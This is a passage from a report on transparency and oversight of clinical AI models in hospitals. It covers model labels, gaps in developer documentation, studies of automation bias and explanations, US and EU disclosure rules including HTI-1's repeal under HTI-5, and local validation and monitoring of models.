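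| Questions or faults | Clinical AI team, extension 4410 |

The software would update the reasons and the missing values at every calculation, and the hospital would rewrite the other lines when it reviews the model. The panel also fits on one screen, which a clinician asked for in *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, a study of a surgical risk score.

The hospital's AI committee needs far more. Its file should contain the formula or as much of it as the developer will release, a description of the patients in the developer's data, results by age, sex and race, a record of every change, and the name of anyone who paid for the tool. It also needs figures like these, again invented, for every 1,000 patients:

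| Alert threshold | Alerts | Correct alerts | Deteriorations without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 25 | 5 |
| 50 | 75 | 15 | 15 |
| 60 | 25 | 8 | 22 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 would catch ten more patients and add 115 false alerts. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many nurses the hospital has, and the doctor on call can't decide that during a shift. The committee should get such figures from the hospital's own patients. Epic (2025) describes validation tools that let hospitals evaluate its models on their own data.

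### The Model Facts label and the CHAI model card

Sendak and colleagues developed the idea of a fact sheet into a standard one-page label called Model Facts, which resembles the product information for food and drugs. It starts with the model's name, location and version, followed by a summary and sections on how the model calculates the score, how it performed in tests, how to use it and when not to.

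The warnings are the most useful part of the label, and papers about models rarely include them. In the example label, for a sepsis model, they limit use to settings where the model has been evaluated. They also rule out using it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, using it in intensive care without further evaluation, and letting the score assign treatment automatically.

A hospital that adopts the model needs a new label with results from its own patients, much as doctors use local resistance data to choose antibiotics. *Accelerating health system innovation* reports that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, where the label originated, creates one for its machine-learning projects. The institute's revised version, *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, adds items to match the 31 source attributes, the facts about each tool that federal rules required EHR developers to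 disclose from January 2025.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, has its own format, the model card. Developers fill it in voluntarily, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*, though CHAI designed it to meet the same federal rules. One completed card covers software from Aidoc that notifies clinicians of suspected bleeding inside the skull. The notification includes a compressed preview of the scan. According to the card, clinicians should use the preview only to decide which images to read first, not to make a diagnosis. A short version of this important warning would do more good under the image, where a doctor would see it at the moment she is tempted to diagnose from the preview.

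*Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* proposes a newer format that requires developers to state when a product has no research behind it. Other labels should copy this rule, because when a label has no entry for outside testing, a reader can't tell whether there was none or someone left it out.

Opinions differ on how technical a label should be. *Ensuring Responsible AI Integration in Healthcare*, from AMIA and Harvard's Division of Clinical Informatics, recommends short labels without formulas or jargon, and more detail for anyone who wants it. It suggests that clinicians and patients may need separate labels. But participants in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study, suggested statistical language that clinicians already know, such as p-values or false positives.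 Separate labels could accommodate both views. Of those two examples, though, only false positives belong on a label, because a p-value can show that a model does better than chance even when most of its alerts are wrong.

### What developers' documents leave out

A good format doesn't help if developers leave much of it blank. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) collected 15 guidelines on reporting predictive models, which together list 220 different items to report. They then read Epic's documentation, as it stood in March 2021, for 12 of its most widely adopted models, including the Deterioration Index and the sepsis model. The median document covered 39% of the items that applied to it.

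This is less serious than it sounds, because a label with 220 items would overwhelm anyone who tried to use it, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, and Epic's documents covered on average 74% of the items on the Model Facts label. The individual gaps are more informative than the total.

| Item | Documents that included it |
|---|---|
| How clinicians should use the model | 12 of 12 |
| AUC | 12 of 12 |
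| Sensitivity | 5 of 12 |
| Results for subgroups of patients | 4 of 12 |
| Results of a test on outside data | 4 of 12 |
| Specificity | 1 of 12 |
| Amount of missing data | 1 of 12 |
| Margin of error for the performance figures | 0 of 12 |
| Plot of predicted against actual risk | 0 of 12 |

A hospital needs both sensitivity and specificity to estimate, using the formula given earlier, how many alerts will be correct on its own wards. At most one document reported both. Eight reported a positive predictive value, which is a poor substitute.

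The reviewers also scored generously. If a document told hospitals to contact a support representative to validate the model, they counted it as describing how to test the model in a new setting. Epic responded to an early version of the paper by adding confidence intervals and details of how it fills in missing data.

A newer audit suggests that the problem extends beyond Epic. *Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements*, a preprint, examined 35 developers' public reports on how they analyse, reduce and govern the risks of their predictive tools. The reports were inconsistent and often incomplete, yet all 35 developers were certified. Certification therefore doesn't guarantee a complete file, and a hospital committee that wants one should ask for the missing items before it signs a contract.

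### Whether clinicians open and use labels

A panel that takes one click to open helps only the people who open it. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to ask their leadership and EHR developer to show them the source attributes, which suggests that the office did not expect clinicians to come across the information during their work.

Logs of other optional information in the record give mixed hints about how often clinicians would look at labels or explanations for an AI tool. In *An electronic health record (EHR) log analysis shows limited clinician engagement*, clinicians at an academic medical centre viewed only 1% of the genetic test results that a research network had placed in patients' records, though they hadn't asked for those results. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, doctors summarising complex cases opened an average of 2.9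 links per review. The average was 5.8 for one case and 0.9 for another, so doctors seem to click when they need something for the task.

Where information about a model appears may matter too. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a model whose predictions appeared in a patient list column and in a summary report on each patient. Over three weeks in 2020, clinicians opened the report 3,374 times, while the scores appeared in 1,122 patient lists. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because one list shows many patients and clinicians had to add the column themselves. Still, clinicians did open a separate page when it contained other data they wanted. A hospital might therefore get more readers by putting facts about a model on a page that staff already use, such as the chart of vital signs, than by creating an "About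 this model" page.

Reading a label doesn't guarantee a better decision. The trial that gave some doctors both ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case comes close to testing a label, but because those doctors saw both, we can't tell which helped them. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the benefit, because doctors can't use an accuracy figure that is the same for every patient to decide which recommendation to doubt.

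### Explanations and biased models

An explanation of an individual output might reveal that the prediction is wrong, which a fixed label can't do. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with the 457 clinicians whose accuracy fell when they saw biased AI. The clinicians were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners or physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

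The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI predictions, with a baseline accuracy of 73%. They then saw three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray marking the areas that influenced the prediction.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients. A doctor who understood such a heatmap had enough information to reject the prediction.

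| Change in accuracy from baseline | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps could therefore be useful, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the harm.

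Heatmaps require a lot of interpretation. The doctor has to see that the colours lie over bone, realise that bone density has little to do with pneumonia, and then conclude that the fault lies with the model rather than with her reading of the picture. She might have done better with a sentence such as "This prediction depends mainly on the patient's age", but the experiment tested only images.

Heatmaps may not add much to a good model either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that could easily be due to chance. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trust. Hospitals shouldn't choose explanations based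 on such ratings, because an explanation that makes people trust both right and wrong predictions can do harm.

Written sources can have that effect too. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors were easier to mislead when they thought a source supported the model. They still distinguished good advice from bad to some extent. They switched from a wrong answer to the model's correct one 64% of the time, nearly twice as often as they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

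For a deterioration score, a list of factors is more practical than a heatmap because a nurse can check each factor at the bedside and may spot a typing error or a measurement from the wrong patient. But the list won't reliably tell the nurse what to do. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, several clinicians in focus groups wanted explanations to emphasise information they could act on, and a list of factors could easily be misread that way. In the invented model, oxygen adds 0.9 to the patient's total because patients who receive it tend to be sicker. Turning the oxygen off would lower the patient's score from 55 to 44 and turn the display green, but it wouldn't mean the patient had improved.

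### Withholding doubtful predictions

The software could hide doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and 45 patients with respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. About half saw all of the model's predictions. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. They had first confirmed that they understood this to mean the patient might or might not have the condition.

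These are the results for the doubtful predictions, about nine in ten of which were wrong:

| | No AI | Doubtful prediction shown | Doubtful prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated, among patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated, among patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment. But clinicians still failed to treat 42 of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31 without AI. They may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, despite what they had confirmed, or concentrated on the diagnoses with a visible score.

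A blank where a score should be could falsely reassure clinicians. Epic's revised sepsis model gives no reliable score in the first hour for a patient without a blood count. A nurse who sees a dash beside that patient's name could take it as mildly good news. "No AI score yet: check for sepsis as usual" would be safer wording, though a hospital should test it before relying on it.

Familiarity with decision support tools might reduce the problem. Among clinicians who had never used one in practice, the rate of missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher when the model deferred than when there was no AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. However, only 78 clinicians had used such tools, and they were also older and more likely to be doctors. Real software also couldn't choose which predictions to hide as the researchers did, because they used the correct diagnoses, which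 hospitals don't have when the prediction is made.

### How much belongs on the screen

People who want more on the screen can point to the question about intensive care. It came up among people planning how to use the model, and even they did not see the danger at once. A doctor covering the ward for one night is much less likely to see it, and she won't click on a warning she has no reason to expect. More information also helps her disagree with the model. If she can see that a green 40 uses a breathing rate from six hours ago, she has good reason to trust her own impression that the patient is getting worse.

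Detailed labels take time to read. At four words a second, a clinician reads a 20-word alert in five seconds and a 400-word label in 100. Over a shift with 12 alerts, that adds up to one minute for the short alerts and 20 minutes for the long labels, and no nurse or doctor would read for that long. The review *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* describes a hospital where nurses ignored most of a model's alerts even without a label attached, and the software kept repeating the alerts because nobody had responded.

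A label that staff don't read can also be worse than no label, because managers may feel they have warned them, and after an accident the developer can point to a warning that the nurse never read. If "AI" appears beside half the items on her screen, she will stop noticing it. These are good reasons to keep the text short, but a score such as "Deterioration: 55" still needs a few more words to explain what it predicts and over what period. The hospital can keep the "AI" mark noticeable by reserving it for risk estimates, suggested orders and drafts, which require her judgement, and by listing minor uses, such as sorted menus, in a register that staff can look up.

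Putting different facts in different places seems best, because the doctor on call and the AI committee make different decisions. But it also lets developers and hospitals hide unfavourable facts. A screen could show an "AI-assisted" badge while the fact that seven in eight alerts are false appears only on page 9 of a file. To prevent this, the hospital should decide where each fact goes by asking what would happen if nobody opened the panel or the file. What an alert predicts belongs on the screen, because a doctor who doesn't know it may do the wrong thing for her patient. The names of the hospitals that supplied the developer's data can go in the file. Her patient is unlikely to suffer if she doesn't know them, but a committee that doesn't know them could choose the wrong model for thousands of patients.

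The warning about intensive care is harder to place. It is rarely relevant, so showing it on every alert would waste space, but a doctor who needed it would not think to open a panel. The hospital could put it on the form for requesting an intensive care bed, where the mistake would happen: "Do not use the mortality score for this decision."

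## What the law requires to be disclosed

No US federal law requires a hospital to label a score as AI, or to warn a doctor on an intensive care form that a mortality model is unsuitable for that decision. The government came closest through its certification of electronic health records (EHRs). From January 2025, it required EHR developers to document most of the facts a hospital's AI committee would want, but it dropped that requirement in October 2026. Device law, civil rights law and state law address some of the same issues, but each was designed for a different purpose.

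### What HTI-1 required of EHR developers

To get a record system certified, a developer submits it for testing against criteria set by ONC, the federal health IT office. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments, as the National Law Review explains, so a developer without certification would struggle to sell to them.

ONC (2024) published the HTI-1 rule in January 2024, adding a certification criterion for two kinds of "decision support interventions". An evidence-based intervention follows a rule that people wrote, such as the warning about warfarin and an antibiotic. A predictive intervention supports decisions with a model that has learned relationships from training data. The predictive definition is broad enough to include a simple regression formula, Epic's sepsis model or a language model that proposes a prescription.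 A tool that only transcribes a conversation fits it less clearly, because transcription doesn't obviously support a decision.

The developer had to provide 31 source attributes, in nine groups, for each predictive tool it supplied. The examples here are for an invented sepsis model.

| Group | Attributes | What they cover | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funder, the value produced and its type | A probability of sepsis within 12 hours, funded by the developer |
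| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | Helps ward nurses choose which adults to reassess |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Unsuitable tasks or patients, known risks and limits | Not for children or for ruling out sepsis |
| Development | 4 | Who was in the training data, sensitive inputs, how representative and relevant the data are | 400,000 stays at three city hospitals; uses age and sex |
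| Fairness process | 2 | Steps taken to make the output fair and reduce bias | Compared error rates by race and refitted the model |
| External validation | 4 | Where, by whom, on which patients and how | A university tested it at two rural hospitals |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the developer's data and on outside data, and effects on patients | AUC of 0.84 on the developer's data and 0.76 outside |
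| Monitoring | 4 | How the developer checks accuracy and fairness over time, and local results | Quarterly review; no local results yet |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the model and corrects problems | Yearly, or within 30 days of finding a fault |

The entries on output and funding are the ones that could have exposed the care-management algorithm and Practice Fusion's pain alert.

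But a developer could comply with HTI-1 even if it marked 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable, including all four on external validation. A certified product could therefore contain a model that nobody had tested outside the developer's own data. Marking an attribute "not available" is still better than leaving it blank, because a committee that reads those words beside "external validation" at least knows what to ask about.

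HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists three acceptable ways to provide the information: direct display, drill-down or a link out of the software. The information therefore did not have to appear on the clinician's screen. For an alert that reads "Sepsis risk: 37", direct display might show the intended use in smaller type underneath. With drill-down, a nurse would click on the score to open a panel. With a link, she might land on a web page with all 31 entries and have to find her way back to the patient's record. The link is the cheapest of the three to build.

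HTI-1 also required developers to analyse and reduce the risks of each predictive tool, including risks to its accuracy, reliability, fairness, safety, security and privacy, and to set policies for how they obtained and used data. They had to publish a summary of these practices, which the preprint on 35 certified developers found was often incomplete. From 1 January 2025, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI* (2023), they also had to review the attributes and the risk practices and update them as necessary.

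### Tools that HTI-1 did not reach

The duty to disclose depended on who supplied a tool, not on who built it or how risky it was. ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a page of official clarifications, explains that the duty covered a tool if the developer had explicitly offered it or given customers the technical means to use it as part of the certified product. For example, a hospital might run three sepsis models: one built by the EHR developer, one built by a start-up and included in the EHR developer's product, and one built by the hospital's own data scientists. The EHR developer had to disclose attributes for the first two, but nobody had to disclose them for the third.

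The rule would also not have covered a start-up that sold its model directly to the hospital, even if the model's scores appeared in the same column as Epic's. Many hospitals build their own models or buy them from third parties, so these exceptions are not rare.

Certified software had to let hospital staff enter attributes for such tools. But Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that ONC did not finalise a proposal to require the software to indicate when another party's attributes were unavailable. A doctor could therefore find a full description for one score and none for another, with no indication that anything was missing.

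This limit makes sense because an EHR developer can't describe the training data of a model it has never seen, and a hospital is better placed to demand the facts from the company it pays. But it still left the hospital with some models that require disclosure and others that don't, and a nurse can't tell from a score which kind produced it.

### Why ONC removed the requirement

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed to scrap the source attributes, less than a year after developers had to start supplying them. It received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, known as HTI-5, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. It is much narrower than the proposal in most respects, removing 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of 34, but it still removes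 the source attributes for decision support.

According to the National Law Review, the regulator's main reason was developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's preference for deregulating AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule, gives two further reasons: compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination.

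The observation about clinicians is probably right, and it is consistent with usage logs for other optional pages in the record. But low usage is weak evidence that the attributes were useless. Suppose a hospital has 4,000 clinicians and a ten-member AI committee. The committee reads a model's attributes, sees that the developer never tested it on patients over 80, and keeps it off the geriatric wards. According to the log, 99.75% of the staff never opened the page, even though the committee used it to decide where the model should run.

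Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the attributes opposed removing them, and that some made this point about governance, procurement and safety teams. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the criterion unchanged. Its position deserves some weight because hospitals would have benefited from any savings that developers passed on.

ONC assumes that developers will invest the savings "rather than directly reduce costs on their end users", as quoted in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The health department estimates that the whole rule will save about $1.55 billion, but this covers far more than decision support. In the text of the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that hospitals will still benefit because developers will have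 more time for their customers' technical needs and lower barriers will increase competition.

Competition could help if hospitals chose products partly for their documentation. A large health system can write the 31 attributes into its next contract and refuse to sign without them. A rural hospital that can afford only one EHR developer can ask for them but has little bargaining power. Under HTI-1, the developer wrote one description of a model for every customer to read. If 200 customers now ask in 200 different ways, the total work may well increase, and those who don't ask will get nothing. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians objected that the change moves the burden of vetting AI onto them. Others warned that features dropped from certification could return as paid extras.

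### What is left of the certification rule

Under HTI-5, certification requires less disclosure about decision support than it did before HTI-1. For years before HTI-1, certified software had to identify a decision support intervention's developer, funding source, publication references and revision dates. HIMSS lists these among the elements HTI-1 carried over. HTI-5 removes the source attributes for both evidence-based and predictive interventions. It also deletes the older clinical decision support criterion, which had expired in January 2025. Certification therefore no longer requires anyone to disclose who funded an alert, even one that follows a fixed rule.

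The law on kickbacks hasn't changed, so it is still illegal for a drug company to pay for an alert as Practice Fusion's sponsor did. The disclosure was useful because an auditor could have checked a written "funding source" entry against the accounts, and a false entry is easier to expose than an omission.

Certified software must still let authorised staff switch on both evidence-based and predictive decision support. It must also collect feedback on evidence-based interventions, so a doctor can report that a drug warning is wrong. Certification does not require this for predictive scores, whose faults a doctor would find harder to explain.

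ONC points out that removing a criterion doesn't oblige developers to remove the function, so a hospital may still find the same model cards in its health record system in 2027. But the cards could go out of date, because the duty to review them has ended too. A card that describes the previous version of a model could mislead a committee more than having no card, so a hospital that relies on these cards should check their dates.

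Legal 500 reports that ONC said it may revisit AI oversight in later rules, including HTI-6, which the health department could propose before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether those rules would bring back any duty to disclose.

### The four tests for exemption from device law

ONC's argument that the FDA looks after the safety of algorithms works only for software that the FDA regulates. Congress put much decision support outside its reach in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software is not a medical device if it meets all four of these criteria:

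1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
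4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them.

The warfarin warning passes easily. It uses the medication list, it is meant for a doctor, and its whole basis can be explained in one sentence: "These two drugs together increase the risk of bleeding." A doctor who disagrees knows exactly which claim she is rejecting. Reviewing every such warning would cost the FDA and hospitals a great deal and protect very few people.

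The requirement for independent review is harder for a learned model to meet. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains how software can meet it. The software or its labelling should describe in plain language its purpose, intended users and patients, the inputs it needs, how its logic works, the data used to develop it, and how well it performed in validation. The output should also show relevant facts about the individual patient's data, such as missing values.

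That last item goes further than HTI-1 did. An exempt tool that followed the FDA's advice would show a nurse that a score of 40 relied on a breathing rate from six hours ago and an assumed blood pH. HTI-1's 31 attributes could not include this, because they described a model in general.

The FDA also considers how much time a doctor has to decide. A doctor who must act within minutes can't realistically read about a model's logic and weigh it against her own judgement, so the agency treats software for time-critical decisions as failing the exemption. The same formula can therefore be exempt in one use and a device in another. A model that estimates the risk of returning to hospital within 30 days gives a discharge planner an afternoon to consider the result, but a similar model sold for deciding which patient a rapid response team should visit now is probably a device.

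The revised guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA's 2022 version expected exempt software to offer a list of options rather than one specific answer. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is sensible, because padding a list with bad options to stay exempt helps nobody.

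### A sepsis score and a suggested order

How the criteria apply to two common outputs, a sepsis score and an antibiotic order, depends greatly on what the clinician can see. The score sends alerts to ward nurses. The order, from the earlier example, is for a seven-day course of antibiotics for a bladder infection, which the software filled in after a doctor mentioned only "an antibiotic".

| Criterion | Sepsis alert | Suggested antibiotic order |
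|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Passes if it uses values that nurses have charted; doubtful if it reads a continuous monitor | Passes |
| Medical information | Passes | Passes, though her past habits are a poor example of it |
| Recommendation to a professional | Doubtful: it gives a risk of one disease and calls for a response | Doubtful: it gives one answer where several may be suitable |
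| Independent review | Fails: the decision is urgent, and the alert seldom shows its reasons | Fails if the order does not show where "seven days" came from |

The sepsis alert is a device under the FDA's interpretation. The agency's 2022 guidance used a sepsis alarm as an example of a device, and in 2024 it authorised Prenosis's sepsis tool. Yet Epic's original sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. Guidance doesn't have the force of law, and developers make the first judgement about whether their own products are devices. A nurse can't tell from the screen whether the FDA has reviewed a sepsis score.

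The order is a closer case, and a small change to the display could decide it. If the software offered two or three suitable antibiotics and wrote "hospital guideline, revised March 2026" beside each one, the doctor could open the guideline, see that it covers her patient and choose. That is the use the exemption is meant for. When the software gives her a completed order with no source, she can only accept or reject it. The developer might reply that the tool only saves her typing and recommends nothing. This is reasonable for the details she spoke aloud, but not for the seven days.

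Congress exempted this software because a professional would stand between it and the patient and could see why it had reached its conclusion. That reason no longer applies when a score appears as a green number under "Deterioration". But developers don't send the FDA software they consider exempt, so nobody at the agency routinely checks whether professionals can in fact see the basis for its conclusions.

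Until HTI-5, a committee could at least look for that basis in the source attributes. Now ONC leaves safety to the FDA, the FDA doesn't regulate software if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, and certification doesn't require the developer to make that basis available. Nonalgorithmic observes that for many tools inside the record, this leaves the rule against discrimination as the only federal minimum requirement.

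A developer that wrongly treats its product as exempt is selling an unauthorised device, and the FDA can act against it. Hospitals can sue over broken contracts, and patients can sue over injuries. But these remedies all depend on someone noticing the problem first. The exemption also requires only that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, not that they do so, and the experiments on labels and explanations give little reason to assume they do.

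### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every US hospital. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, from paper flowcharts to neural networks. The hospital is responsible whoever supplied the tool, so the regulation also covers the hospital-built models that HTI-1 does not.

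Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Using such an input isn't forbidden. Age belongs in a model of deterioration, for example, because older patients are more likely to deteriorate. HTI-5 doesn't change this duty, but it removes one means of fulfilling it. ONC had advised clinicians that the source attributes, which included whether a tool used race or age, could help them comply.

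A small hospital might have nine predictive models from its EHR developer. Under HTI-1, someone at the hospital could read all nine descriptions and list the sensitive inputs in a morning. From 2027, that person may have to write to the developer about each model. If the developer doesn't answer, the hospital still has its legal duty, but its "reasonable efforts" may consist only of sending those emails.

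The regulation requires hospitals to look for certain sensitive inputs in their tools, but a hospital that did only that could have missed the care-management algorithm, whose bias came from predicting cost. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but the hospital would have to compare results between groups of patients to discover the problem. The regulation does not require the hospital to tell its clinicians or patients what it finds.

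### What the EU will require

European device law has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. In Europe, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device, usually in a class that an outside body must assess. The EU's AI Act treats most AI in those classes as high-risk, which creates two duties that directly affect what clinicians can notice.

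Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it properly. The system must come with instructions that state its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. These instructions resemble the US source attributes and have the same weakness, because they go to the hospital and a nurse may never see them.

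Article 14 requires human oversight, and US law has no similar requirement. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The hospital has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it. For a sepsis score, nurses would need to know that a low score can be wrong as well as be able to override it, and somebody would need the power to switch the model off. Article 14 assumes that these people know the system is running.

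None of this applies to hospitals' high-risk systems yet. A law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately as high-risk, such as triaging emergency patients. Hospitals that use AI from that list to make or assist decisions about people will also have to inform those people. The list doesn't cover most ward models, so patients may have no right to be told about a model that scores them on a ward, even if they must be told about one used to triage them.

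Even the later date isn't entirely settled. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to device law that would take medical devices out of the direct scope of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. A hospital buying a system now could reasonably ask for the Article 13 information in its contract rather than wait for the outcome.

### Whether hospitals must tell patients

In July 2020, the health news outlet STAT found that hospitals using AI were generally not telling patients about it. One large health system in Minnesota had used a model in discharge planning for tens of thousands of patients since early 2019, and few if any of them knew. Doctors and executives saw little to gain from telling them. They regarded the models as one input among many and worried that explaining them would take time from more useful conversations.

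The case against disclosure has some merit. Doctors don't ask permission to use a formula to estimate kidney function, and a patient with pneumonia would rather hear about her treatment than about the formula behind a risk score. But she has an interest in knowing if a score helped decide when she went home, particularly if she felt too ill to leave, because she might then have asked whether anyone had examined her that morning.

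Federal law still imposes no general duty to tell patients when AI is used. Some states have created their own disclosure duties, which cover different uses. California's law, in force since January 2025, applies to messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information. Each message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed it.

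This exemption relies on a doctor's review, which the study of 20 primary care doctors called into question. In California, a reply that attributes a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis to a stomach bug would need a disclaimer if software sent it alone, but not if a doctor had skimmed it first. The law gives hospitals a reason to have somebody look at every message, which will catch some errors, but the parent will think the doctor wrote the message.

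Texas requires disclosure more widely. Since September 2025, practitioners who use AI to help with diagnosis or to recommend treatment from a patient's record have had to tell the patient and review the records that the AI creates. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure of AI used in health care by the first day of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Lawyers have read this requirement as covering private providers too, although its wording refers back to a section about government agencies.

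California's law would therefore not require anyone to tell the patient with pneumonia about her deterioration score, because nobody sent her a message. In Texas, she would probably have to be told, but that depends on her doctor knowing where the score came from, which a heading such as "Deterioration" doesn't show. The safest course for a Texas hospital is to tell every patient at admission that it uses AI, and many will probably do so with a line on a form.

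These state laws could change quickly. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the duties in California and Texas stand unless a court or Congress removes them.

A line on an admission form can satisfy the legal duty, but the patient learns only that the hospital uses AI somewhere. A notice on the item itself would be more useful in at least one case, that of visit notes, which many patients can read online. The woman who used to take ibuprofen is the only reader who knows for certain that the line listing it as a current medication is false. She could correct it if the note included the notice "AI drafted this from your conversation; tell us if anything is wrong".

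## How hospitals can monitor models their staff do not notice

Hospitals need ways to find faults in AI models that don't depend on patients or clinicians noticing them. A patient who reads her notes can correct a false line about ibuprofen, but neither she nor her doctor can tell how often the drafting tool makes that mistake. A doctor would need months of alerts to notice that a score had become less accurate. Most of the methods for finding such faults are ordinary quality control, and they work best in a set order because each step supplies something the next one needs.

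### Finding out which models are running

A hospital has to start with a list of its active models, which can be hard to compile. The 2024 hospital survey asked for the person who knew most about each hospital's health IT. Even so, Everson and colleagues found that respondents at 102 hospitals, about 5% of the total, did not know whether their hospital used generative AI in its record system.

The EHR developer can't supply a complete list of the AI models a hospital uses. Richwine and colleagues report that 41% of hospitals using AI for clinical decision support in 2025 had tools both from their EHR developer and from elsewhere. Contracts and invoices show the outside products but not the models that staff have built. They also don't show functions added by a software update, because the update doesn't require a new contract or payment.

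The IT team can catch models that arrive with a software update by comparing the system before and after each one. The comparison should cover which calculations run on a timer, which database fields hold scores, and which columns, alerts and drafting buttons staff can see. If it turns up a new "fall risk" calculation that runs every hour on all adult wards, for example, the hospital can test it or switch it off before nurses start to rely on it.

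Each entry should give the model's version, purpose, threshold and inputs, the places where its output appears, and any other software that uses its score. People often leave out the inputs and the other software, which matter most when other software or data changes. If there had been a list of the codes each tool depends on, whoever changed the code for amiodarone in Boston could have seen that this would stop a reminder.

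### Testing on local patients before launch

The next step is local validation, which tests the model on the hospital's own past patients. This catches models that don't suit the hospital's patients. The test needs past patients' measurements, the time each was taken, and a definition of the outcome that the hospital has chosen itself.

Some of these faults are easy to repair. *Predicting readmission or death after discharge from the ICU* (2023) describes models whose predicted risks matched actual outcomes poorly when first tested in a new setting. The researchers corrected the predictions with isotonic regression, which replaces each predicted risk with the rate at which the outcome occurred among patients with similar predictions, without reversing the risk order of any two patients.

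A small hospital may not have enough patients for a useful test. If it expects a sensitivity of 80% and wants to measure it to within 10 percentage points, the number of patients with the condition that it needs is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.1^2} \approx 62$$

A large hospital may see 62 cases of sepsis in a few weeks, but a rural one could need a year or more. A hospital needs about 62 cases in each group to compare men with women, or Black patients with White patients.

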